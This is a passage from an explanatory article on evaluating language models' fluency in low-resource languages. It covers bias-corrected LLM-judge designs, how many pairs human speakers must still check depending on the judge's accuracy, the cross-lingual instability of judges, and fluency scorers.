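Each term is the share of pairs won by the old model, and λ is larger when the judge's choices follow the speakers' more closely. Any bias the judge has towards the new model appears in both of the last two terms, so it cancels. This design can support the same claim as a fully human test, but how much it saves depends on the judge. The table assumes that speakers are nearly evenly split, that the judge's errors are balanced, and that the judge assesses an unlimited number of pairs.

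| Judge agrees with speakers on | A 10-point preference appears, uncorrected, as | Pairs that speakers must check |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of pairs | 2 points | 594 |
| 70% | 4 | 520 |
| 80% | 6 | 396 |
| 90% | 8 | 223 |

With a judge at 60%, speakers have only 25 fewer pairs to judge out of 619, so the developer might as well ask them about every pair. Even at 80%, speakers still have to judge nearly two-thirds of the pairs. A check on 50 pairs can reveal that a judge is useless, but is too small to confirm a five-point margin.

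The sample also has to come from the language being tested and the two model versions being compared. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) generated customer-support dialogues with identical settings in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, and found that judges' rankings of models still shifted between languages. If a check doesn't carry over even between languages as closely related as Finnish and Estonian, it is unlikely to carry over from Swahili to Igbo.

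Choosing between the old and new answers also takes less effort than marking each one separately. The annotators working for Watts and colleagues found it easier and quicker, and the judge's agreement with them was higher (0.49 against 0.31). A developer who can afford only 100 pairs can support a margin of 12 points, which would rule out a difference as big as the one between the two closest Norwegian models. But paired comparison shows only whether the writing changed. If both versions write bad Khmer, readers may still split evenly, so an even split doesn't show that the Khmer is good.

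A third option is to train a scorer for fluency alone, like the Norwegian one, which matched 85.5% of readers' clear preferences. It can score every answer from every training run almost for free, so it is useful for catching a sudden drop and showing speakers where to look. It can't support a no-loss claim by itself, because it may favour the style of the model it came from and won't detect a rude verb ending or a lost dialect unless its training covered them. If it were as accurate on closer pairs, using it as the judge in the corrected design would cut the human work from 619 pairs to about 310.

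Building an automatic judge takes a model that already writes the language well, plus learners' essays or a decent translation system. The Bashkir researchers leave training their own judge to future work. For Livonian, a good enough judge would reduce each speaker's work to about two hours, but someone would have to build it from the 2.6 million characters of text that Purason and colleagues had, roughly the length of four or five novels.
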